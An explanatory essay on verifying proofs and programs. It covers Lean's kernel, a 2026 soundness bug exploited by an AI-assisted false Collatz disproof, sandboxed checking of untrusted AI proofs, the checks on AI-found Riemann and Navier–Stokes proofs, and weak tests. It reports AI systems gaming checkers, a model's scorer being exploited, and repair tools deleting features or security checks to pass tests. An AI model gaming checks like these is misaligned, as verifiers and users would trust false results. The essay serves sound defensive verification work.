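1. To prove that numbers with some property exist, it is enough to give an example and prove that it has the property. The example is 83 and 97.
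2. A certain procedure tests whether 1 < 83, 1 < 97 and 83 × 97 = 8051. If it returns "true", all three hold.
3. The procedure returns "true".

Lean's kernel then checks that each step follows one of its rules. For the third step, it repeats the calculation. It also checks that the steps prove exactly the statement in the first line. If the author had proposed 87 and 93, `decide` would have failed. If a faulty tactic had reported success anyway, the kernel would have calculated 8091 and rejected the proof.

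Most of this work is checking *types*. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, to prevent errors such as multiplying a number by a word. Lean treats each statement as a type and each of its proofs as an object of that type. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* therefore compares the kernel to a compiler, the program that translates code for a computer and rejects code whose types don't fit.

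### Why the kernel is small

Keeping the final check in a small program, the kernel, lets people use tactics without trusting them. Even if a tactic contains mistakes or a language model writes the whole proof, the kernel still has to accept the result. Programmers can concentrate on examining the kernel, which doesn't have to grow when mathematicians add theorems to the library.

The idea of letting only a few trusted functions create theorems goes back to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s, which had one such function for each rule of logic. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) explains that users could write their own code to construct proofs without compromising correctness, because that code had to go through the trusted functions.

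Lean also keeps the complete proof, so a different program can check it later. A system meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if a simple program can check its proofs independently of whatever found them. Pollack recommended this approach because anyone who distrusts someone else's checker can write their own.

Even a small proof checker can have a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. According to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, people have found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped to develop, and in many others.

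### Axioms and placeholders

Every proof starts from some *axioms*, statements that it may use without proving them. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, the manual from the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, lists three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that either can replace the other in a proof.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. For example, someone who builds fractions from pairs of whole numbers can use it to make 1/2 and 2/4 equal.
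- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any collection that isn't empty, without giving a rule for picking it.

Together these axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, which mathematicians normally take for granted.

Authors can also leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of an argument. Lean gives a warning but lets them continue, which is useful while they are working on a long proof. The placeholder uses an axiom called `sorryAx` that proves anything. If a minor result in one file contains a `sorry`, a theorem in another file that relies on it may look complete.

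The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof, or one it relies on, is unfinished. The list also includes any axiom the author added, so if someone declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "proved" it in one line, that axiom would appear in the list.

Another possible entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means the proof relied on the result of running compiled code. Running compiled code is faster than having the kernel repeat the calculation, but a compiler bug could make a false theorem look proved.

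### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in Rust. According to Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), no axioms were reported for the disproof.

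*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had gone wrong. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that Lean defines as having no proof. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could prove any statement, and Brossard later used it to prove that 0 = 1. Lean accepted the result even at its strictest settings, as did a tool that replays finished proofs through the kernel.

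The fault concerned types defined in terms of other types. For example, a family tree can consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a kind of list made just for family trees.

Some types also have *phantom parameters*, which have no effect on the type's contents. For example, a box type might have a colour label that nothing inside the box depends on. When the kernel generated an auxiliary type for such a box, it left out the label and so never checked the expression written there. An expression that broke the type rules could therefore go unnoticed and later help to prove `False`.

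Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel. The disproof bypassed this check with a *metaprogram*, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. The metaprogram sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stressed that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

Nanoda did check the label but had an unrelated bug. A Lean proof can take one part out of a larger object, such as the first number in a pair, using an instruction that names the object's type. The older version of nanoda didn't verify that name. The part of the false disproof that Lean's kernel didn't check contained an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

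The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Joachim Breitner suggested improvements to it. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), dated 28 July, includes the fix. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug earlier, and a fix was available a week before the kernel bug became known. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof.

### Whether the two bugs were a coincidence

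It seems unlikely that one proof would happen to exploit two unrelated bugs, especially when one of them had just become public. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, it only needed to find one new bug and a way to combine the two. Breitner suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find this sort of bug, so several discoveries at about the same time would be unsurprising.

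Other discoveries support Breitner's explanation. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, fixed three more soundness bugs that AI testing had uncovered. These discoveries don't show whether Kumar's model had seen the nanoda report, and both explanations could be partly right.

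De Moura concluded that checking a proof with a second, independent program still works if both are up to date, because fooling them took two separate bugs. This is true, but the usual calculation for independent checks assumes that errors coincide only by chance, which is too optimistic when someone can design a proof to fool both programs. AI models could make designing such a proof easier, much as AlphaEvolve's search exploited the mistakes in its scorer. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that this "is going to keep happening".

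A second checker is also less useful if it copies the first. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its code for these definitions was translated from the kernel's. Nanoda didn't share that fault, but it accepted the disproof because of a bug of its own.

### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

Metaprograms are a further danger because Lean runs them while building a proof. A malicious one could interfere with Lean itself, so that its "no errors" message can't be trusted. In June 2026, Lean FRO launched Comparator, a tool for handling proofs that people have reason to distrust.

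To use Comparator, someone first writes the statement they want proved, without using any of the prover's files. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer where the proof's code can do little damage, and exports it as plain data. Lean's kernel, other checkers or both then examine this data outside the sandbox, without running any of the prover's code. Comparator also checks that the proof establishes the original statement. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* recommends this process for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes and proofs from AI systems that may not share their users' aims.

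Comparator would have protected users against Hulin's bug, which required a malicious program to run alongside the kernel. It did not protect them against the bug in the Collatz disproof, because the bad definition remained after the export. Lean FRO therefore warns that some kernel bugs can affect Comparator unless users add an external checker such as nanoda.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

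On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread.

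Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He acknowledged that he did not fully understand some of the methods Claude had used. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that the checks would take weeks, but the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, announced the next day that the proof was correct.

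According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities checked that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis properly, that the code compiled, that the theorem matched the expected statement, and that the proof was valid.

**The statement.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It came from work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described about a year and a half before Alpöge and Claude began their main work on the problem. In words, the definition is:

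For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The definition makes an exception for s = 1 because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no natural value at 1. If their theorem really used this definition, Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted it to make the proof easier. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that the theorem used it.

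Such tools are necessary because a theorem's appearance on the screen can mislead a reader. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that a file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid, since 1 × 0 is 0, and the file passes the ordinary checks. But Lean still displays a plus sign, so a reader would think the theorem was about addition.

Dozens of people rebuilt the library from Alpöge's files without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof's only direct outside dependency was Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and published a log of his checks. Because the build succeeded on many computers, a damaged copy or a fault in one machine is very unlikely to explain the result.

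Sutherland found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs contained no hidden `sorry` and didn't assume the hypothesis under another name. The axiom check alone couldn't rule out a kernel bug, since the false Collatz disproof had also passed it.

The communities ran several checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. HeadTopics reports that nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over 3. Lean4lean also accepted all the files, but five of them passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps. The five initial failures were false rejections, which delayed him but didn't cast doubt on the proof.

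Reports differ slightly on how far the checking had progressed by 22 November. Unwire.hk describes the replay through Lean's kernel as complete, while menow.fr reports that Sutherland's log still listed some full replays as running that afternoon. By then, several other checkers had accepted the exported proof.

The communities' certificate covered the original Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered a more general version, about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

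### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

Since two checkers had wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof, acceptance by Lean's kernel and nanoda alone would have left some doubt. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, added a different kind of evidence because, as Mint (2026) reports, both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Testing can show only that a checker rejected the bad proofs people tried. A proof that the checker is correct covers every possible input, including proofs an AI system has designed to exploit a bug. The missing check in Lean's kernel, for example, would have made such a proof impossible to complete. People can examine the correctness proof once and then rely on it for every theorem the checker accepts.

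Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a logic as powerful as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So a proof that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a falsehood has to assume something beyond that logic. Another program also has to check this correctness proof, and that program could have bugs. But such a bug would matter only if it had hidden a real mistake in con-leche or con-ron, that mistake happened to let an error in the Riemann proof through, and the other checkers missed the error too.

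Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer program is checking another's work. It says that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The Collatz episode weakens this argument for proofs that exploit different bugs in different versions. The evidence for the Riemann proof is stronger because it includes checkers with correctness proofs and because the developers had fixed the known bugs by November.

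In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, explained that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times Australia. He also wanted formal verification to be complete first. In any case, the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

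### What is still trusted

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug. This is nearly true of the proof's steps, but the checkers also rely on some of the same things.

One thing left to trust is the hardware. A processor can have a design fault, and a stray particle occasionally changes a value in memory. Pollack thought machine-checked mathematics therefore differs in principle from ordinary mathematics, because it depends on knowledge of the physical world. In practice, people can make hardware errors very unlikely to matter by repeating the check on different computers, as they did here.

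Users of a proof checker also have to trust the compiler, which translates the checker's human-readable code into a form a computer can run. A proof that the code is correct doesn't automatically cover this translation. Lean's kernel is written in C++ and nanoda in Rust, so they use different compilers, and a fault in one compiler would probably affect only one of the two checkers.

Users also depend on the software that displays the kernel's results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. Someone looking at the screen could have believed that Lean had verified the theorem. The fault was in a function for extracting part of a text, not in the kernel. The security company had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

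Using several checkers doesn't help if the logic itself is inconsistent, because there would then be a proof of 0 = 1 that follows every rule, and even a perfect checker would accept it. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when we also assume that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians expect that it does, since decades of work have produced no contradiction, but they cannot prove it without assuming something at least as strong.

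All the checkers also start from the same statement. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, they could all correctly accept a proof about the wrong function. A mathematician has to judge whether the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions it depends on describe what Riemann meant, but this doesn't require reading 17 million lines.

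## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

When a formal statement doesn't say what its author meant, a better proof checker won't help, because the checker has made no mistake.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a cash machine never pays out more than the customer has. He writes this in Lean:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 :=
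  Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean must give a natural number, so 50 − 80 is 0. The theorem therefore holds even for someone who withdraws 80 from an account containing 50. Its proof uses only the fact that no natural number is less than zero. The proof contains no `sorry` and needs no extra axioms, and every sound checker will accept it. If the programmer had written `withdrawal ≤ balance` instead, he could not have proved it for all withdrawals, because it is false when the withdrawal is 80 and the balance is 50.

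Lean users call such results *junk values*. Loeffler and Stoll give the example of 1/0, which Lean also sets to 0. Junk values are convenient because they give functions a value everywhere, and they do no harm as long as a theorem's meaning doesn't depend on them.

A statement can also be true because its premise never holds. "If an even number divides 8051, it is greater than a million" is true because 8051 is odd, so no even number divides it. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously* true. The mistake is obvious here, but it is harder to notice when a premise has ten technical conditions and two of them contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from such a premise.

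### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős asked which numbers are sums of powers of a few chosen bases, using each power at most once. If you subtract 1 from each base and add up the reciprocals of the results, the total must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and it found a proof that Lean accepted. But this version counted 1 as a power of every base (3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰), which makes the problem much easier. The powers in order are then

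1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

Each power is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so no number is skipped. The three 1s make every number up to 3, adding the 3 makes every number up to 6, adding the 4 makes every number up to 10, and so on. This works for any suitable bases. When the next power is M, the smaller powers of each base d add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), and the sum of these totals over all the bases is at least M − 1.

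The harder version leaves out 1, and more generally all powers below some chosen size. The question is whether the remaining powers still make every sufficiently large number, provided the bases have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 can no longer be made, and the short argument no longer rules out gaps among larger numbers.

Aristotle's proof was correct. The mistake came partly from Erdős, who left out a condition in some of his papers, so even a faithful formalisation of those papers gives the easy problem.

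### A definition written before the proof

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis carried less risk of this kind because it used Mathlib's existing definition. Someone who writes a statement and its proof together may adjust the statement when they get stuck on the proof, perhaps without noticing. The definition is also short enough for many people to read in full. In December 2025, almost a year before the proof, the mathematician Elliot Glazer already thought that people had thoroughly scrutinised it. He was replying to Rute (2025), who had asked in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* how outsiders could use Lean to settle claims about famous problems.

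A short definition can still contain a mistake. Loeffler and Stoll recall a scare about the first version of the formal Riemann hypothesis, which didn't make an exception for s = 1. Lean gives the zeta function an unplanned junk value there. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.98, so the first version avoided this problem by luck.

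The definition depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is longer. Loeffler and Stoll tested that longer definition by using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step have no common factor. The proof relies on the zeta function and related functions, so a serious mistake in their definitions would probably have made it fail.

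### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

| | Fluid filling all of space | Flow that repeats periodically |
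|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth | A | B |
| With some smooth outside force, a smooth flow can break down | C | D |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

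Small details of the formal statement matter a great deal here. One of the equations is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f the outside force. Anyone can choose a flow that speeds up without limit and solve this equation for the force that would produce it. That force would normally become infinite too, so the result would say nothing interesting about fluids. The difficulty lies in keeping f smooth while u blows up, and a formal statement that forgot to require a smooth force would be easy to prove.

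According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the published Lean code includes this requirement. It proves that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. The version for all of space rules out only those solutions whose energy stays bounded. OpenAI identifies these theorems with C and D, and provides files for checking the proof with Comparator. Someone still has to compare the statement in those files with Clay's description.

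Google DeepMind had separately formalised all four alternatives before the proof appeared, and its *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* shows how much care this takes. The fluid must be incompressible, which means that a quantity called the divergence is zero everywhere. Lean gives the divergence the junk value 0 wherever the flow is too jagged for it to exist, so a jagged flow would count as incompressible. A separate condition rules this out by requiring the flow to be smooth. Even Clay's own description had to be corrected, because it omitted the requirement that the pressure repeat in the periodic case. A Lean proof that OpenAI's version of C implies Google DeepMind's would be good evidence that OpenAI had formalised the right problem.

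Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, speaks of the problem as solved in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). His view is important evidence because few people are better placed to judge what the description means. But many mathematicians had been more interested in fluids with no outside force, and Scientific American describes outside forcing as an often-ignored part of the prize problem. OpenAI's theorem can therefore match the official wording exactly and still leave open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

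Outside checking has also found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports this finding from a study that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge published on 6 October. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

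### A verified compression library

Programmers can also use Lean to prove that software works. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression library, and proofs about it. They proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so it doesn't establish that the files get smaller.

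*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The programmer who ran the experiment first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't assume the code had no bugs and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two faults elsewhere.

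One fault was in the *runtime*, the C++ code that Lean programs rely on to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The computer can count only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and then starts again from 0. If a file makes the program request 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves just 23, and the program can write far past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime works.

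The other fault was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code used the size stated in an archive for its contents without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file. Someone could have specified that lean-zip must do this too, and trying to prove it would have exposed the fault.

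The theorems may not fully explain the lack of memory errors in the verified code, because Lean's design prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs, as Claude noted in its own assessment. The experiment also had no ordinary compression library for comparison. The post mentions earlier evidence from CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. In 2011, researchers who tested it found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes, which suggests that proofs do prevent errors in the code they cover.

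Specifying software is often harder than specifying mathematics, because nobody has written down everything a program should do. Cade Metz reports in *The New York Times* that several companies are building AI systems to verify the world's software, but someone must first specify how each program should behave. Designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use a program.

### Ways to check a statement

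Experts can check a statement by reading it, even if they don't understand its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check whether its formal statement matched the problem. They were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The statement covers only half of the prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

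Rute recommends that a trusted person write the statement in advance, in a "challenge file" that leaves the proof blank. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard divides the work similarly. Proposed problems go through careful review, and Comparator checks the solutions. But readers tend to see what they expect, so someone who knows what a cash machine should do can easily read the minus sign in `balance - withdrawal` as ordinary subtraction.

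Trying small cases can reveal that a formal statement is not the one that was meant. The cash machine theorem looks wrong as soon as someone tries a balance of 50 and a withdrawal of 80. For a statement with a premise, the most useful test is to find an example that satisfies the premise, since a vacuous statement has none. In Erdős problem 124, a reader who asked how to make the number 1 would have discovered that the formal version counts 1 as a power, but not whether Erdős wanted to count it. Small cases help less with statements about smooth flows in infinite space, where even one example can be hard to construct.

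One way to test whether a formal statement means what people think is to derive familiar results from it. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland checked whether the Riemann proof could also establish statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Some of these concern only how the primes are spread and don't involve the zeta function, so deriving one would catch many mistakes in Mathlib's definition of the function. The method works less well for a new theorem, which may have few known consequences, and somebody also has to formalise the consequences correctly.

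Someone who hasn't seen the original problem can translate the formal statement back into ordinary words, and a second person can compare the translation with the original. This catches a missing condition if the translator is literal enough not to add it. A language model can translate quickly, but it may recognise a famous problem and describe that problem instead of the code. It may also translate Lean's subtraction as ordinary subtraction, hiding a mistake that the translation should expose.

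Two people can independently formalise a problem, then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. A failed attempt often reveals where the versions differ. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a mistake that both versions share. For example, two careful people who started from the same incomplete paper by Erdős could both have formalised the easy problem.

These methods are most practical for famous problems, because many experts know what the statement should be. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow pointed out that a lemma from an ordinary paper is much harder to check. The average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the one in the text, even with a cooperative author.

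### Correct does not mean new

Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be a discovery. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom's site listed the problems as "open", but he explained that this meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

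Finding forgotten solutions is useful work, and people could object to Weil's claim without doubting the mathematics. The claim was wrong about the history of the problems. A proof checker can't detect that kind of mistake, or show whether a result is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting.

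Checking that a result is new requires searching the literature. A single earlier paper proves that it isn't, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper, especially one that used different terms or solved the problem in passing.

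## Testing program code

Most programs have no formal proof. Programmers instead run a program on a collection of inputs, called a *test suite*, and compare each output with what they expected. Testing is quick and doesn't need a complete specification, but a test suite covers only a finite sample of what a program can do. For example, a programmer might test a function that takes two lists of whole numbers on a dozen of its infinitely many possible inputs.

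Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, the collection of short programming tasks. The task is to return the numbers that two lists share, in increasing order and without repeats. ChatGPT's function, slightly simplified, was:

```
def common(list1, list2):
    shared = sorted(set(list1) & set(list2))
    return list(set(shared))
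```

The second line finds the shared numbers and sorts them. The last line turns the result into a Python *set* and back into a list, which can undo the sorting because a set has no guaranteed order. The function passes these three HumanEval tests but fails a fourth that Liu and colleagues added:

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
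| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The usual version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. All three original tests have an 8 in the first list only.

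### What a run of passes shows

Random tests can put a limit on how often a program fails. Suppose a program fails on a share q of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The chance that the program passes every test is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. If all n tests pass, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that

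failure rate < 3/n, approximately.

For example, 300 passes with no failures put an upper limit of about 1% on the program's failure rate, and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%. A program with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time.

The limit applies only to the kind of inputs the tester drew. If someone tests `common` on random lists of numbers from 0 to 7, it will pass a million tests out of a million. The tester can correctly conclude that it almost never fails on such lists, but can't conclude anything from these tests about lists that contain an 8.

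Söhnlein and Saglietti, software engineers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, list the conditions for such a calculation. Choosing or running one test must not affect another, each kind of input must appear as often as in real use, and no test may fail. The failure rate should also be roughly the same across the inputs, an assumption they consider realistic for components with a narrow function. When these conditions hold, 46,052 passed tests give 99% confidence that the program's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 runs.

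Hand-written tests don't meet these conditions. A programmer picks inputs that come to mind, which often resemble one another and rarely match the mix of inputs in real use. Programmers also usually repair a program until it passes the suite, so the final passes aren't a fresh sample. Three hundred passing hand-written tests therefore don't show that the failure rate is below 1%.

Hand-picked tests can still be better than random tests at finding faults. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes testing to find failures, for which peculiar inputs are appropriate, from testing to gain confidence. Suppose a calendar program fails only on 29 February, one day in 1,461. Three hundred random dates have an 81% chance of missing it, but a programmer who thinks of leap years will try it immediately.

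Engineers sometimes test software under nearly ideal conditions. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its failure rate had to be below one in 1,000 emergencies. The utility company had a simulator that could produce realistic sensor readings, and 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 99% confidence that the program met this requirement.

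If the program fails, its developers have to repair it and test it again. Littlewood and Wright warn against repeating the same test, because a program that is retested often enough will eventually pass by luck, whatever its true failure rate. They propose basing the length of the next test on when the failure occurred. By their calculation, if the program fails on the first emergency, the repaired version must handle 6,634 more without a mistake, but if it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version must handle only 2,033 more. Their rule assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a worse fault.

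Even a valid limit on the failure rate may not be low enough. A program that runs a million times a day and fails 1% of the time fails 10,000 times a day. The limit also does not protect against an attacker, who can look for an input that makes the program fail and use it every time.

### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers had trouble with weak tests before language models could write useful code. Around 2010, they built systems to repair faulty programs automatically. One of them, GenProg, kept changing a program until it found a modified version, called a *patch*, that passed the test suite. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects.

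Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, none of the patches even produced the right outputs on the existing tests. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which signals "no error", and ignored its output.

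The remaining 18 defects had patches that gave the right outputs on the test suite, but most of these patches worked by removing features. Of GenProg's 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. If a feature crashes and no other test uses it, deleting the feature makes the whole suite pass. Some patches also removed security checks. To confirm this explanation, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, and correct patches for 3 of them, so it did at least as well as GenProg.

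Qi and colleagues then corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It found no patches. The better tests had lowered the false acceptance rate, but they didn't help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues suggest that the changes GenProg could make included few correct patches. They also point out that most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so the number of tests passed gave the search almost no guidance.

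Language models write much better code, but weak tests still let wrong programs through. Liu and colleagues enlarged HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764.1 with a system called EvalPlus. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 demanding inputs per task, then generated many more by slightly changing these, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. To find the right output for each input, they ran a correct solution they had written or checked themselves.

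On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests was therefore wrong. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones.

Most of the improvement came from a few well-chosen tests. Liu and colleagues selected about four extra tests per task because those tests caught wrong programs from other models, and they alone lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. Tests selected to run every branch of the correct solution lowered it only to 86.0%. A test can run a faulty line of code without exposing the fault, because the fault may affect only some inputs.

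### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Passing tests is also a lower standard than people apply to real software. The *maintainers* of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that others can understand and modify. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares these standards. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, and the model passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time.

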